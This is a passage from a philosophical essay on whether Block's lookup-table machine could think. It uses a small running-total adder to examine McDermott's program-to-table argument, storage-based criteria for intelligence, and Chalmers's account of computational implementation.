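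The register is a simple example of formation. Nobody stored that complete reply; its last word came from the judge. Suppose there are 1,000 possible names and the rest of the conversation needs a million nodes. If we describe the machine by its total states, we have to list a billion of them, one for each combination of a node and a name. They form the same enormous tree that the programmer was trying to avoid. The description no longer shows any formation, even though the machine still inserts names into sentences.

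Inserting a name is a kind of formation, but a program that prints form letters does that too. So even if thought requires formation, a machine needs much more than that to think.

### Never in the same state twice

Merging makes it possible to return to an earlier state. The ordinary adder can return to a total of 0 repeatedly, but no path in the full tree leads back to an earlier node. Someone might therefore suggest that the table doesn't think because it never returns to the same state.

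McDermott answers that complex computations hardly ever repeat a total state. If a computer program were an accurate model of a person, it would almost certainly not repeat one during an hour's conversation. For example, a player who remembers earlier games of tic-tac-toe doesn't begin the next one in the same state, even though the board is empty again. The diary adder never repeats a state either, though it adds on every turn. Attaching a turn counter to the ordinary adder would stop it from repeating states too, and it's hard to see why that addition would make a machine less capable of thought.

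A related complaint is that the table will repeat a conversation exactly if someone restarts it and types the same things. McDermott replies that this would be true of any program, or any physical system, that one could reset to its original state. We can't reset people, but that is a limit on what we can do and not obviously a fact about what thinking is.

Some states recur in a person's thinking, but they are smaller than a total state. Someone may use her belief that the shop closes at six when she plans her afternoon and again at 5:50, though much else in her mind has changed. In the 84-row table, no conversation uses the same row twice. This difference could be important, but we need component states to describe it.

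### Selection and formation among the parts

We should therefore apply Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's test to a machine's parts rather than to its total states. At that level, selecting a reply still differs from forming one. In the table, the reply to the history 1, 3 is in row 180 before anyone enters anything. In the diary adder, the gates produce it on the second turn from the old total and the new number. Anyone who opened both machines beforehand could find the reply only in the table.

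Part of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's account needs to change, however. They sum up their diagnosis by saying that Blockhead's input-output profile at one time does not depend in the right way on its earlier profiles. A profile is the set of replies a machine would give to the possible next inputs. The table and the diary adder go through the same profiles in the same order, whatever the user enters, so profiles alone can't distinguish them. The machines differ in how each comes to have its next profile.

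The sundial comparison has a similar problem. The chip holds the tree on Tuesday mainly because it held the tree on Monday, just as the sundial exists on Tuesday mainly because it existed on Monday. The lookup tree does worse than the sundial only if we compare one node with another rather than the whole chip with itself a day later. It may be right to look at the nodes, since they contain the replies, but then we are already dividing the machine into parts.

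The past does form something in the table, the bits of the marker, but those bits serve only to name a node. An engineer could renumber all 85 nodes at random and rewire the chip to match without changing any stored reply. In the diary adder, the past forms more than a pointer to an item stored elsewhere, because the newest total is itself the reply and the gates use it to make the next one.

Pelczar doubts any of this matters. Suppose that before Pelczar was born, a demon wrote down in a notebook every way his brain might ever be disposed to respond. This obviously wouldn't prevent him from having a mind. Now suppose his brain states can't cause one another, and at each moment the demon consults the notebook and puts his brain into the appropriate state. Pelczar thinks he would still have all his actual beliefs and desires. He points out that many early modern philosophers thought all causation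 over time worked like this, with God in the demon's role.

The first case is convincing, but it doesn't count against the need for formation, because the notebook has no part in producing his thoughts. The second case is much more like the table, so it is unlikely to convince anyone who thinks the table is mindless. A demon who supplies every thought from a notebook resembles the brain scientist with the probe, except that the demon never stops. The comparison with God may not help either, because a God who worked out each state from the one before would be closer to the adder than to the table.

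The memory with 16 rows, one for each combination of an old total and a new number, is a harder case. It is as static as the 84-row table, because each turn only selects one of the stored totals and nothing the user enters can change the rows. But it has no row for the history 1, 3, 2. It forms the reply from three selections, looking up 0 and 1, then 1 and 3, then 0 and 2, and using the total from each lookup to find the next row.

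So whether the past selects something or forms it can depend on whether we ask about a single step or about the reply to a whole conversation. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson did not have to choose between these questions, because each stored item in their tree already belongs to a complete history. But someone applying their test to a machine that retrieves small items and combines them has to say which item the past is supposed to form.

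## A program turned into a lookup table step by step

McDermott's second argument is about a table that actually stores its replies one by one. He starts with a program that models a person and turns it into the table through steps that never alter its replies. He then asks at which step the intelligence disappeared, and finds no plausible answer.

Like the first argument, this one assumes only that such a program is possible, and it leaves conscious experience aside. The program would have a state for each of the person's psychological states, and in that state it would believe and intend whatever the person does. McDermott points out that much of cognitive science makes this assumption. He finds it hard to see how scientific psychology could be possible if every model of the brain, however detailed, had to leave out something crucial. A reader who rejects the assumption has already decided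 that no program could have a mind, and doesn't need the table to reach that conclusion.

The assumption is fair to Block, who allows that people may one day make an intelligent machine by giving it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. He says that machine's intelligence would be its own.

### The theorem and its proof

The starting program is a loop with a knowledge base, its store of beliefs. On each pass, it reads a remark from the judge, reacts to it and starts again with an updated knowledge base. A clock stops everything after an hour. McDermott's theorem is that, under these conditions, a series of "meaning-preserving" transformations can turn the loop into a sequence of if-statements with the same structure as the lookup table. A transformation preserves meaning if the new program gives the same outputs as the old one for the same inputs. The term comes from work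 on compilers, which translate programs and often speed them up.

The proof in his appendix goes roughly as follows:

1. Add a variable that holds an upper limit on the time left. Each pass subtracts the least time the judge could have taken to type the remark and the time the reply takes, so the limit keeps falling.
2. After the instruction that reads a remark, put a separate branch for every remark the judge could type, about 10^367 of them.
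3. Within a branch, the remark and the knowledge base are both fixed, so work out the reaction in advance, including any random choices. The reaction shrinks to an instruction to print a particular string at particular times. The updated knowledge base is fixed too.
4. Each branch ends by starting the loop again. Replace that instruction with a copy of the loop and return to step 2. Because the time limit keeps falling, every branch eventually ends.
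5. Rearrange the nested branches into one long list, in which each entry checks the judge's remarks so far and prints a reply.

The knowledge base disappears during the conversion. At the start, the program has an entry recording that its husband is called Herb. At the end, "Herb" appears in a huge number of replies to questions about him, and the program no longer needs the entry.

### The same steps on the running-total program

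The running-total device can be written as a program that loops three times. Suppose the program stores the total as two bits and updates them the same way the adder's gates do.

If an engineer stops this program after the user has entered 1, she finds the bits 01. If the next number is 3, the program should reply 0. She can make it reply 3 instead by changing the low bit, 2 by changing the high bit, or 1 by changing both. She can also change the variable that counts the passes.

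The first transformation, called loop unrolling, replaces the loop with three copies of its contents. Compilers do this to save time. The program no longer needs the counting variable, because its place in the instructions now shows which turn it is. The engineer can still set the two bits of the total separately. But there are now three copies of the rule for adding, so a fault in one copy affects fewer replies. Cutting the carry in the original adder made 36 of the 84 replies wrong. The same fault in the second copy makes 20 replies wrong, and in the third copy 16. In the first copy it makes none wrong, because the old total there is always 0.

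Next, the program gets separate branches for each value of the total. The second-turn branch for a total of 1 has four lines, one for each number the user might enter. The line for 3, for example, prints 0 and leads to the third-turn branch for a total of 0. Every sum has already been done during the transformation, so the program needs no bits for the total and records it only by which branch it has reached. The engineer can move the program from the branch for 1 to the branch for 3, which has the same effect as changing the high bit did. But she can no longer change one bit of the total and leave the other alone. The computer stores its place in the program as a binary address, but changing a bit of that address could send the program anywhere, depending on how the compiler arranged the instructions.

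Finally, the program gets a separate branch for each history. The histories 1, 3 and 2, 2 now lead to different branches, although both give a total of 0. The third turn has 16 branches instead of four, so the engineer can move the program to more places. Many of these moves, such as moving it from the branch for 1, 3 to the branch for 2, 2, don't change any later reply.

| Version | What the engineer can set separately | Size for three turns | Size for ten turns |
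|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Low bit, high bit, pass count | 1 adding rule | 1 adding rule |
| Copies of the loop | Low bit, high bit | 3 adding rules | 10 adding rules |
| A branch for each total | Current branch only | 36 lines | 148 lines |
| A branch for each history | Current branch only | 84 lines | 1,398,100 lines |

The program therefore loses its independent bits when it gets a branch for each total, and it stops merging histories when it gets a branch for each history.

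McDermott's last rearrangement brings back some separate states. An entry in the final list might be "if the first number was 1 and the second was 3, print 0", so the program has to store the numbers. If it stores them in three ordinary slots, it has the history buffer again, and the engineer can set each slot separately. But the slots hold parts of the input, while the lost bits were parts of a result the program had computed. Counting the states an engineer can set separately would not reveal this difference.

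### Fading without a boundary

In this small example, we can say where the adding stops. The program with three copies of the loop adds whenever the user enters a number, and the program with a branch for each total never adds. McDermott could correctly reply that this change can be divided into smaller ones, since the compiler could replace the 36 possible sums with stored answers one at a time. After ten replacements, the program would still calculate 26 sums when they came up and have stored answers for the other ten.

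No single replacement stops the program from adding, but by the end it no longer works out any sums. A property can fade this way without a sharp boundary, just as a heap of sand can disappear one grain at a time. So even if no single step removes the intelligence from the model of a person, the final table may have none.

McDermott makes a related argument about tables written by actors. If an actor types the replies live, the judge is talking to the actor. The same is true if a crowd of actors records replies to every possible next remark, or works two or three turns ahead. Eventually they record the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees "no credible boundary, even a fuzzy one" between delays that leave the judge talking to the actors and delays that do not. He concludes that a table written by actors merely transmits their thoughts, however long ago they wrote it, so he wants a way to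 produce the table without any thinkers.

It isn't clear that he has found one. In step 3 of the proof, the compiler works out the program's reaction to every remark in advance by carrying out the program's operations for that remark. It has to do the sums to fill in the running-total table, and it has to run the model of a person through every possible hour of conversation to fill in the conversational table. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", and the rules for applying them may well be. But if running the model amounts to thinking, running it inside a compiler probably does too. The table would then be a recording of that thinking, and McDermott would need to explain why it is any better than a recording of actors.

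He also argues that compilers make changes of this sort all the time, and that the difference between the model and the table may look large only because we are not used to seeing the changes carried so far. But some ordinary optimisations do remove a calculation. A program that calculates the first thousand digits of pi needs no input, so a thorough compiler could reduce it to an instruction to print those digits. The new program has the same output but doesn't calculate pi. Compilers preserve a program's meaning only in the sense that they keep its behaviour the same, and Block denies that the same behaviour guarantees the same intelligence.

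McDermott anticipates the objection that his steps replace real thoughts with mere dispositions to behave. Philosophers stopped defining beliefs as dispositions partly because the definitions seemed endless and kept referring to other mental states. McDermott replies that a finite definition is possible here because only finitely many things can happen in an hour of typed conversation. In the running-total table, for example, we can define "the total is 1" as "one of these 21 histories has occurred".

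This definition is correct, but it leaves out a causal difference. In the loop, the same two bits are set the same way after all 21 histories, and if there is another turn, they help cause the next reply. The table instead has 21 separate states. Someone can group them under one description, but no part of the table has the same function in all of them.

### The lookup routine and the whole system

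McDermott says critics of the table confuse its lookup routine with the whole system. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, for example, compare the table to someone who can give square roots only by looking them up, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott calls this misplaced anthropomorphism because the critic imagines a person doing the job of one part of a computer, then credits the whole computer with only as much understanding as that person would need.

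The choice of part can be arbitrary, because computers work in layers. Java programs run on a "virtual machine", a piece of software that uses a list of codes to determine its next step. Another machine underneath looks up the instructions that run the virtual machine. These lookups don't mean that a Java program can only look things up.

McDermott adds that the table would not remember looking anything up. If the original model could remember being asked three arithmetic problems, he thinks the table could be in a state corresponding to that memory. But no state of the model corresponds to remembering a search through stored replies, just as people don't remember sending signals from the hippocampus to the frontal lobe.

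This is a good answer to anyone who calls the table mindless because its search routine is simple, since the adder's gates are just as simple. But the comparison between the four versions of the running-total program is about whether the same parts of the whole program, including all the stored replies, help to produce different replies. It doesn't depend on imagining a clerk who searches the table.

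### Storage as the mark of the change

Another proposal is that the amount of storage marks the change from thinking to looking up. If so, we might not need to choose a grain. A ten-turn table needs 1,398,100 rows and about 2.8 million bits for its replies, while the adder still needs only two bits for its total.

The program with a branch for each total gains only 16 lines with each extra turn. Its size explodes with the length of the conversation only after it stops merging histories.

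Losing the separate bits also increases storage, though this is hard to see with such small numbers. If the device worked with 32-bit numbers, a standard adding circuit would need about 150 gates. A program with a branch for each total would need a line for every combination of a total and a new number, or 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) lines on each turn after the first. Storage therefore grows exponentially with the number of bits in each number when the separate bits are lost, and with the number of turns when the merging is lost.

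Block discusses a rule against the second kind of explosion. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. At a 1978 conference, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used this idea against Block's machine. Under such a rule, the capacity to reply sensibly is perhaps intelligence only if the system exercises it without an exponential explosion of search.

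Block answers with a dilemma about what averting an explosion means. If it means postponing the explosion long enough to pass the test, a version of his machine might succeed. Its designers could limit the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English and imitate someone who rambles and gets bored. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may fail, because our own methods may work only on tasks short enough to keep the explosion manageable. The running-total table can postpone the explosion for a while. The ten-turn version takes up about 350 kilobytes, and even the twenty-turn version, at about 370 gigabytes, would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

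Block also describes machines that such a rule would not exclude. One controls a robot by calculating the paths of all the elementary particles in your body. Simulating another hour means solving the same equations for longer, so it need not involve a combinatorial explosion. Block thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too, though he admitted he had given only part of an argument. He also doubted the intelligence of a robot that works from a theory of your psychology. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reports that Block later said this claim about simulations went too far, which weakens Block's use of such machines against the rule.

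Shieber's version of the rule avoids half of the dilemma. He proposes that an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. He limits storage because searching the tree is simple but the tree itself is enormous. He argues that the rule is not ad hoc, because it is a precise way of requiring that the agent has not memorised its responses.

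This is only a sufficient condition for intelligence, so failing it doesn't imply that the table is unintelligent, or that people would be if their brains needed exponential storage. Showing that the table is unintelligent would require a necessary condition, and the second half of Block's dilemma would then apply again.

We can still use storage limits to infer what kind of machine we are talking to. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) assumes that a judge speaks 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information. Even with one bit in every Planck volume, a table the size of the universe could cover only about 36.6 seconds of speech. Making the universe ten times as old adds 0.6 seconds, because each second of speech multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If signals also need time to cross the store,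 the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds of speech.

So if a machine keeps up a conversation for an hour, we can be confident that it isn't using a table of this kind. But this doesn't explain why such a table would lack intelligence if one could exist.

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a finite table could pass any test of limited length, so computability theory can't show that machines must fail such a test. Someone who thinks they must fail has to argue that passing would take an impossible amount of time, memory or program code.

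Aaronson also discusses a common response to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Critics say that Searle encourages us to imagine something as simple as a giant table. If the program were compact and efficient, they argue, we could explain its success only by supposing that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this response extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to endorse such a weighty claim. As he reads it, the compact program would be sentient because its use of resources grew no faster than a polynomial, such as the square of the conversation's length.

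The response doesn't need that claim. Compactness may be a sign that a program contains concepts and can reason, and those abilities may be what make it a mind. Similarly, if a machine gives correct running totals for as long as we like while storing only two bits from turn to turn, we can infer from its small store that it isn't looking up whole histories.

### Two scores for behaviour per unit of storage

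Two papers from April 2026 turn the storage proposal into a number. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines a system's "intelligence density" as:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

Here N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, and C is the length of the program and data needed to specify it. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. A system "memorizes" if C grows with N, and it "knows" a domain if N can grow without limit while C stays the same.

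Choi considers a table with a reply for every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It has 10^400 entries and takes up about 10^403 bits, so its score is about 10^-400. By contrast, brains and language models count as knowing. An adding circuit falls in between. It computes but doesn't know, because it needs more gates to add longer numbers, whereas a written procedure for addition can handle numbers of any length.

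Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, proposes a similar ratio:

κ = W / I

W measures a system's successful output over a given period, and equals the number of output symbols multiplied by the natural logarithm of the size of the output alphabet. I is the information that the system must keep available to produce its replies without working everything out again. For a table, the ratio W/I is M/(V × m), where M is the number of symbols produced, V is the number of stored replies and m is their average length. As the table covers longer conversations, V grows extremely fast and the ratio approaches zero. A compact system keeps a limited stock of reusable elements and rules, so its ratio does not fall toward zero.

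Fagan calls this ratio "operational consciousness", but it measures something different from what we usually mean by consciousness. Someone who thinks silently for an hour produces no output and scores zero for that hour. The score also rises with use. In one conversation, the three-turn table produces three of its 84 stored replies and scores about 0.04. After 28 conversations, its score is 1.

Choi's score depends heavily on how we count outputs. If each history counts as a separate output, the running-total table's score falls from about 0.04 for three turns to 0.000007 for ten, while the adder's score roughly triples. If we instead count only the device's four different replies, the adder's score doesn't grow at all, and by this measure the adder doesn't "know" how to keep a running total. Choi's worked examples support both ways of counting, because they count every pair of inputs for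 an adding circuit but only the two possible outputs for a single gate.

### Whether a storage score explains the difference

Both scores also depend on the level of description. Described by its parts, the diary adder, which records all its totals, needs 20 bits for ten totals, a turn counter and four gates. If we instead list every state of the whole machine, we need 1,398,101 entries. Choi accepts that C depends on the level of description and notes that multiplying C by a constant doesn't affect how the score grows. Switching from parts to whole-machine states does affect the growth, because each extra turn adds only a few bits to the description by parts but makes the list of states about four times as long.

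Using the shortest possible description wouldn't help, because the running-total table would then be almost as compact as the adder. One short rule specifies the entire table: each row holds the remainder when the sum of its history is divided by 4. Choi and Fagan both avoid this by counting the table's replies as the machine stores them. That is sensible, but it means we have to consider how the machine is organised as well as what it computes.

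A domain that grows without limit raises the same issue. No human could hold a conversation forever, so Choi separates a fixed program from the working memory it uses, such as paper or a computer's memory. Block discussed a similar distinction in 1981. He pointed out that we must distinguish people's memory from the mechanisms that process language before we can say that people could continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory. He warned that the two might be inseparable, in which case it makes no sense to talk about adding memory without changing the rest.

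Choi comes closer to an explanation by attributing the difference between a table and a procedure to reuse. An addition procedure needs little storage because it stores the carry rule once and applies it to every digit of every pair of numbers. A table scores low because it has a separate entry for each answer.

The amount a machine stores also doesn't always indicate how it is organised. Suppose a machine has a short adding program and a large blank memory. When switched on, it works out all 1,398,100 replies for a ten-turn conversation and writes them into the memory. From then on, it answers only by looking them up. Choi's measure counts what the machine contains before the program runs and leaves out working memory, so it groups this machine with the adder, but Fagan's measure counts the stored replies, so it groups the machine with the table. In effect, the machine has carried out McDermott's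 transformation on itself. It did all its adding before the first question, so the length of its original program gives no information about what its parts are doing when it answers the third.

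## Chalmers's requirement that a system have separate interacting parts

To say what a machine's parts are doing when it answers a question, we need to know when a physical object has one causal structure rather than another. David Chalmers gives a detailed account of this in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012). He says a physical system implements a computation when its causes and effects follow the same pattern as the computation's formal steps.

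Chalmers worked out much of the detail of this requirement in his reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. If Putnam were right, a rock would have any causal structure we chose, and the causal-interaction criterion would exclude nothing.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam starts with the simplest kind of finite-state automaton, one that takes no inputs. His example alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam considers an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Gravity and radiation from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Its states during the seven minutes can be labeled s1 to s7. If *a* means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and *b* means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through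 *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall implements the word processor Wordstar.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" isn't a real state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that the states of an ordinary computer are also disjunctions, of electrical signals in different places.

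A rock can't answer questions, so for automata with inputs and outputs Putnam claims only that a system implements every automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares. This version matters more for lookup tables, because if a thinking person implements some automaton, a table that gives the same replies would implement it too. Nothing inside the table could then count against its having a mind. Putnam concluded that functionalism would imply behaviourism.

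### Transitions that never occur

Chalmers replies that Putnam has only described what the rock did, while an automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. To implement the automaton, the rock must reliably go from *a* to *b*, however it came to be in *a*. Putnam gives no reason to think the rock would have gone through the same sequence if, in Sprevak's example, one extra photon had hit it at the start. An automaton may also have transitions that don't come up on a particular run, such as C to D, and the object must be disposed to make those too.

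This requirement distinguishes a lookup table from a recording. A conversation with the running-total device uses three of its 84 rows, and the other 81 affect nothing. A strip containing only those three replies would produce the same outputs, but it would have no reply if the user entered a different number. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

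Some philosophers deny that unused possibilities can matter. Chalmers mentions an argument by Maudlin, who found it implausible that blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could change someone's conscious experience. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, also rejects Chalmers's answer to Putnam. If unused possibilities don't matter to thinking either, the table is no better than the strip during that one conversation.

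The requirement is too weak when each state is a single label. Chalmers shows this himself by adding a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock reliably goes through a long series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose the automaton has the transitions A to B, B to A, C to D and D to C. With the dial at 1, we count the odd-numbered clock states as A and the even-numbered ones as B. With the dial at 2, we count them as C and D. Every transition is now lawful, including those that never occur, because the object would have alternated between C and D if someone had set the dial to 2. So a rock with a clock and a dial implements this automaton, and a similar construction works for any other automaton without inputs, as long as the clock doesn't run out of states.

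Inputs make the task harder, because the object must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. Chalmers finds that it is enough to add an input memory, which enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Any system that has an input memory, a dial and the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. He imagines two people who behave alike and each carry a video camera and a dial. If minds depended on automata of this kind, they would have to be mentally alike too.

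A lookup table already has an input memory, its history buffer. The running-total table doesn't need a dial either. Its buffer and turn counter together have 85 states, including the starting state. If we group these by the total so far, there are 22 states for 0 and 21 each for 1, 2 and 3. Whenever the table is in one of the states for 1 and receives a 3, for example, it moves to one of the states for 0. The table therefore implements the adder's four-state automaton, at least until the conversation ends on the third turn.

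Chalmers saw that this might apply to Block's machine. He wondered whether a finite tree should count, since its transitions fail at the outer edge, but added that human lives are finite too. He found even the conclusion that an infinite lookup table would be as conscious as a person troubling.

Chalmers also gives a second argument for the same conclusion. If a system implements both a complicated automaton and a simpler one that can produce the same behaviour, its cognitive properties plausibly come from the simpler one. But any two automata with the same input-output behaviour can be reduced to a single simplest one, just as merging histories reduced the table's tree to the adder's four states. So systems that behave alike would have the same cognitive properties. Chalmers concludes that we must either give up the principle about simpler automata or stop using single-label states to describe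 minds.

### States made of parts

Chalmers takes the second option. He replaces each single label with a list of component states, written [S1, S2, ..., Sn], and calls the result a combinatorial-state automaton. A rule for each component determines its next value from the previous list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton if it has a part for each component, each part occupies its own region of space, and the parts reliably change one another according to the rules.

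The adder's automaton has two components, the high bit H and the low bit L of the total. If *h* and *l* are the high and low bits of the new number, the rules are:

New L = L XOR *l*

New H = H XOR *h* XOR (L AND *l*)

The last term is the carry. In the adder, H and L are two storage cells, and an engineer can change either one without changing the other.

The table doesn't implement this automaton. L depends on the bits in the low chain of the buffer, but H depends on both the low chain and the high one. For example, the histories 1, 0 and 1, 1 leave the same bits in the high chain, but their totals, 1 and 2, have different high bits. So no two separate regions of the buffer can serve as H and L. The two output wires are separate and show the total, but they don't cause the next total. If an engineer forces them from 1 to 2 and the user then enters 3, the table still outputs 0.

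The diary adder, which stores its earlier totals, does implement the automaton, because the newest total has its own high and low cells and the gates use them on the next turn. We can therefore distinguish the diary adder from the table by Chalmers's requirement, although not by their total states.

Without the condition that components occupy separate regions, we could define H as "any buffer state whose total is 2 or 3" and L as "any buffer state whose total is odd", and the table would pass. Chalmers shows that, in general, if components can be arbitrary groupings of the whole system's states, a structured automaton is no harder to implement than one with single labels. But he admits that the condition may be too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, a value can move while a pointer records its location, so it has no permanent region. He suggests a looser kind of independence, or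 a two-stage definition that treats the pointers as components too.

Chalmers also found that some false implementations still meet this requirement. In one example, each of three components records everything that was in all three at the previous step, plus the new input. These records contain enough information for us to interpret them as the states of any three-component automaton, with every transition lawful. The records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long. A system that implemented a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

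Like Block's machine, this system is logically possible though nobody could build it. Chalmers still thinks we should exclude it, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. The running-total device shows how this might work. In the adder, the same four gates always change the total from 1 to 0 when the new input is 3. The table uses five different rows for that change, one for each history with a total of 1 that a 3 can follow. Chalmers leaves it to future work to spell out what uniformity means.

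### The table's own structure

The running-total table has a structure of separate parts, even though it doesn't implement the adder's automaton. It has 178 components: eight cells in its buffer and counter, 84 decoder lines that lead to replies, 84 rows and two output wires. If one step is the time a signal takes to pass from one stage of the circuit to the next, the interactions listed earlier give each component a simple rule. (A row's rule is to keep its contents.) The components are in separate places and affect one another reliably, so the table implements a combinatorial-state automaton, and a much larger one than the adder does.

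Chalmers argues that complex automata of this kind are very hard to implement by accident. An automaton with 1,000 components that each have ten possible values has 10^1000 combinations, and a system implementing it must respond correctly to every one. This is a good answer to Putnam, since a rock has essentially no chance of meeting the requirement. But the requirement also favours the lookup table. Its rows each have four possible values and its other components have two, which gives about 7 × 10^78 combinations, compared with the adder's four. A full-size conversational table would have vastly more. If thinking only required a complex structure of interacting parts, Block's machine would be an excellent candidate for thinking.

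One of Sprevak's complaints about Chalmers's formalism is that it can't distinguish data from the parts that control what happens to it. The formalism therefore can't express the objection that the rows are just data and shouldn't count as parts. In a Turing machine, for example, the symbols on the tape are data and the states of the head control what happens to them. When the machine is translated into a combinatorial-state automaton, both become entries in one long list. The translation also mixes the machine's program with its background architecture, such as the requirement that the head pass over every square between the first and the 15,000th. One could label each component as data or control, but Sprevak argues that other kinds of computer need different labels, and that the distinctions would then depend mostly on the labels rather than on the formalism.

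In the lookup table, the same list includes the buffer, the decoder and the stored replies. The formalism therefore doesn't distinguish circuits that would work with any contents from the contents themselves. That distinction seemed a promising way to explain what is wrong with the table.

### Which structures count

Chalmers argues that most mental properties depend on a system's causal topology, the abstract pattern of interaction among its parts, and not on complexity alone. Flying is different, because an aeroplane can keep the same causal topology while on the ground. If Chalmers is right, anything with a brain's causal topology would share the brain's mental properties, apart from those that depend on the environment, such as knowledge. He mentions Block's lookup tables as a reason not to base this claim on behaviour, since a system might behave in the right way and have no mind.

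The table doesn't have the causal topology of the brain whose conversation it reproduces, so Chalmers's argument gives us no reason to think it has that brain's thoughts. However, sharing a brain's structure is only sufficient for having a mind, not necessary. Block's Martians, who also lack our structure, could still be intelligent.

The running-total device has a counterpart to the Martian, a circuit that keeps the last three numbers in a buffer and adds them afresh on every turn. This circuit doesn't implement the adder's two-component automaton, for the same reasons that the table doesn't. The high and low bits of its total have no separate regions in the buffer, and its output wires have no effect on the next total. But the circuit clearly adds, so the table's failure to match the adder doesn't show that the table can't add. Likewise, the table's failure to match a brain doesn't show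 that it can't think.

To exclude the table, we would need a list of all the structures that suffice for thought, or a feature they share. Chalmers offers neither. He says that some class of computations suffices for a mind, and that his account of implementation is the easy half of the story.

Chalmers says that any system has causal topology at several levels, and that the one that matters for cognition is "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior". For the brain, he thinks this is probably the level of neurons or a higher one. He can't just mean fine enough to predict behaviour, because total states already do that. The table's present node and the next number determine its reply. If he means fine enough to show which parts produce the behaviour, the description of the table has to include the buffer and the decoder. That reading applies the same standard to the brain and the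 table, but it gives us no reason to conclude that the table fails his requirement.

Chalmers also accepts that an object implements many computations at once, as his own computer was running a text editor and a clock program. We can then ask whether the object has any structure, at any grain, that suffices for a mind. We don't have to choose a fine description for the brain and a coarse one for the table, because we can check every structure in both against the same list of structures that suffice. The difficulty is deciding which structures belong on that list.

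In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir argues that even a complete list would have strange results. He describes a gate with two inputs and three ranges of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if only high voltages count as 1, and OR if middle voltages count as 1 too. Both descriptions are lawful and use the same physical quantity. Shagrir thinks an engineer could combine such gates into one machine that implements two different automata of equal complexity, each sufficient for a mind.

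Chalmers accepts that one physical system may have two minds, and proposes that mental properties belong to a system together with an automaton rather than to the system alone. Shagrir thinks the result makes it doubtful that implementing an automaton is enough for a mind.

Shagrir also considers Matthias Scheutz's proposal to fix the grouping of physical states in advance, using an established theory such as circuit theory. Shagrir replies that this suits computer scientists, who can choose a grouping because it serves their purposes. Functionalists want to explain minds in terms of structure, so they can't choose a grouping on the grounds that it gives minds to people but not to rocks. The same objection applies to anyone who chooses a description of a lookup table because it makes the table fail Chalmers's requirement.

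Two other accounts of implementation leave this choice to judgement or context. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realisation as a primitive concept, which we can clarify but not define in other terms. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that what a system computes is relative to a way of regarding it, which the context makes salient. This may be enough for scientific practice, but if the criterion relied on it, whether the table thinks could depend on how someone happened to regard it.

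### Finding the parts from use and from breakdowns

Cognitive scientists seldom use combinatorial-state automata. In *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, Egan (2012) points out that their models usually specify the mathematical function a system computes. In one model, the visual system computes a moving object's three-dimensional shape from three views of four points. In another, a desert ant finds its way home by computing the direction and distance to its nest. Egan argues that redescribing such models as combinatorial-state automata can add structure that isn't there.

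Her own method is to set the grain by what a device's users can detect. Even if some quantum-level changes in a rock matched the rules of addition, people couldn't use it as a calculator because they couldn't read the answers. Inside the brain, the users are other neural processes, which don't respond to quantum-level changes either.

This gives a reason, independent of whether we like the result, for choosing a grain. Applied to the running-total table, it picks out the bits in the buffer, since the decoder responds to each one. So the table still has interacting parts. Describing the table by the function it computes doesn't distinguish it from the adder either, because both compute the same function.

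Miłkowski (2011) argues in *Beyond Formal Structure* that Chalmers's formalism leaves out too much. He imagines a Turing machine made of steel and rubber, whose worn-out head tears the paper tape. An engineer could predict this from a blueprint but not from a list of formal states. We can learn how a system works from its breakdowns, as with brain injuries, and from its reaction times. For example, a simple adder for long numbers takes longer to compute 999 + 1 than 111 + 1 because the carry has to pass through every digit, whereas a table could take the same time for both.

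Miłkowski also requires that we identify a mechanism's parts at a lower level, independently of the computation we attribute to them. This rules out Putnam's *a* and *b*, which correspond to nothing in a physical description of the rock. It also rules out the "high bit of the total" in the lookup table's buffer, because nobody examining the chip would find a part that corresponds to it. The cells, decoder lines and rows meet the requirement, since they appear on any diagram of the chip. The requirement therefore gives us a better list of the table's parts, but we can't use it to determine which lists of parts belong to things that think.

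### What a component's rule can hide

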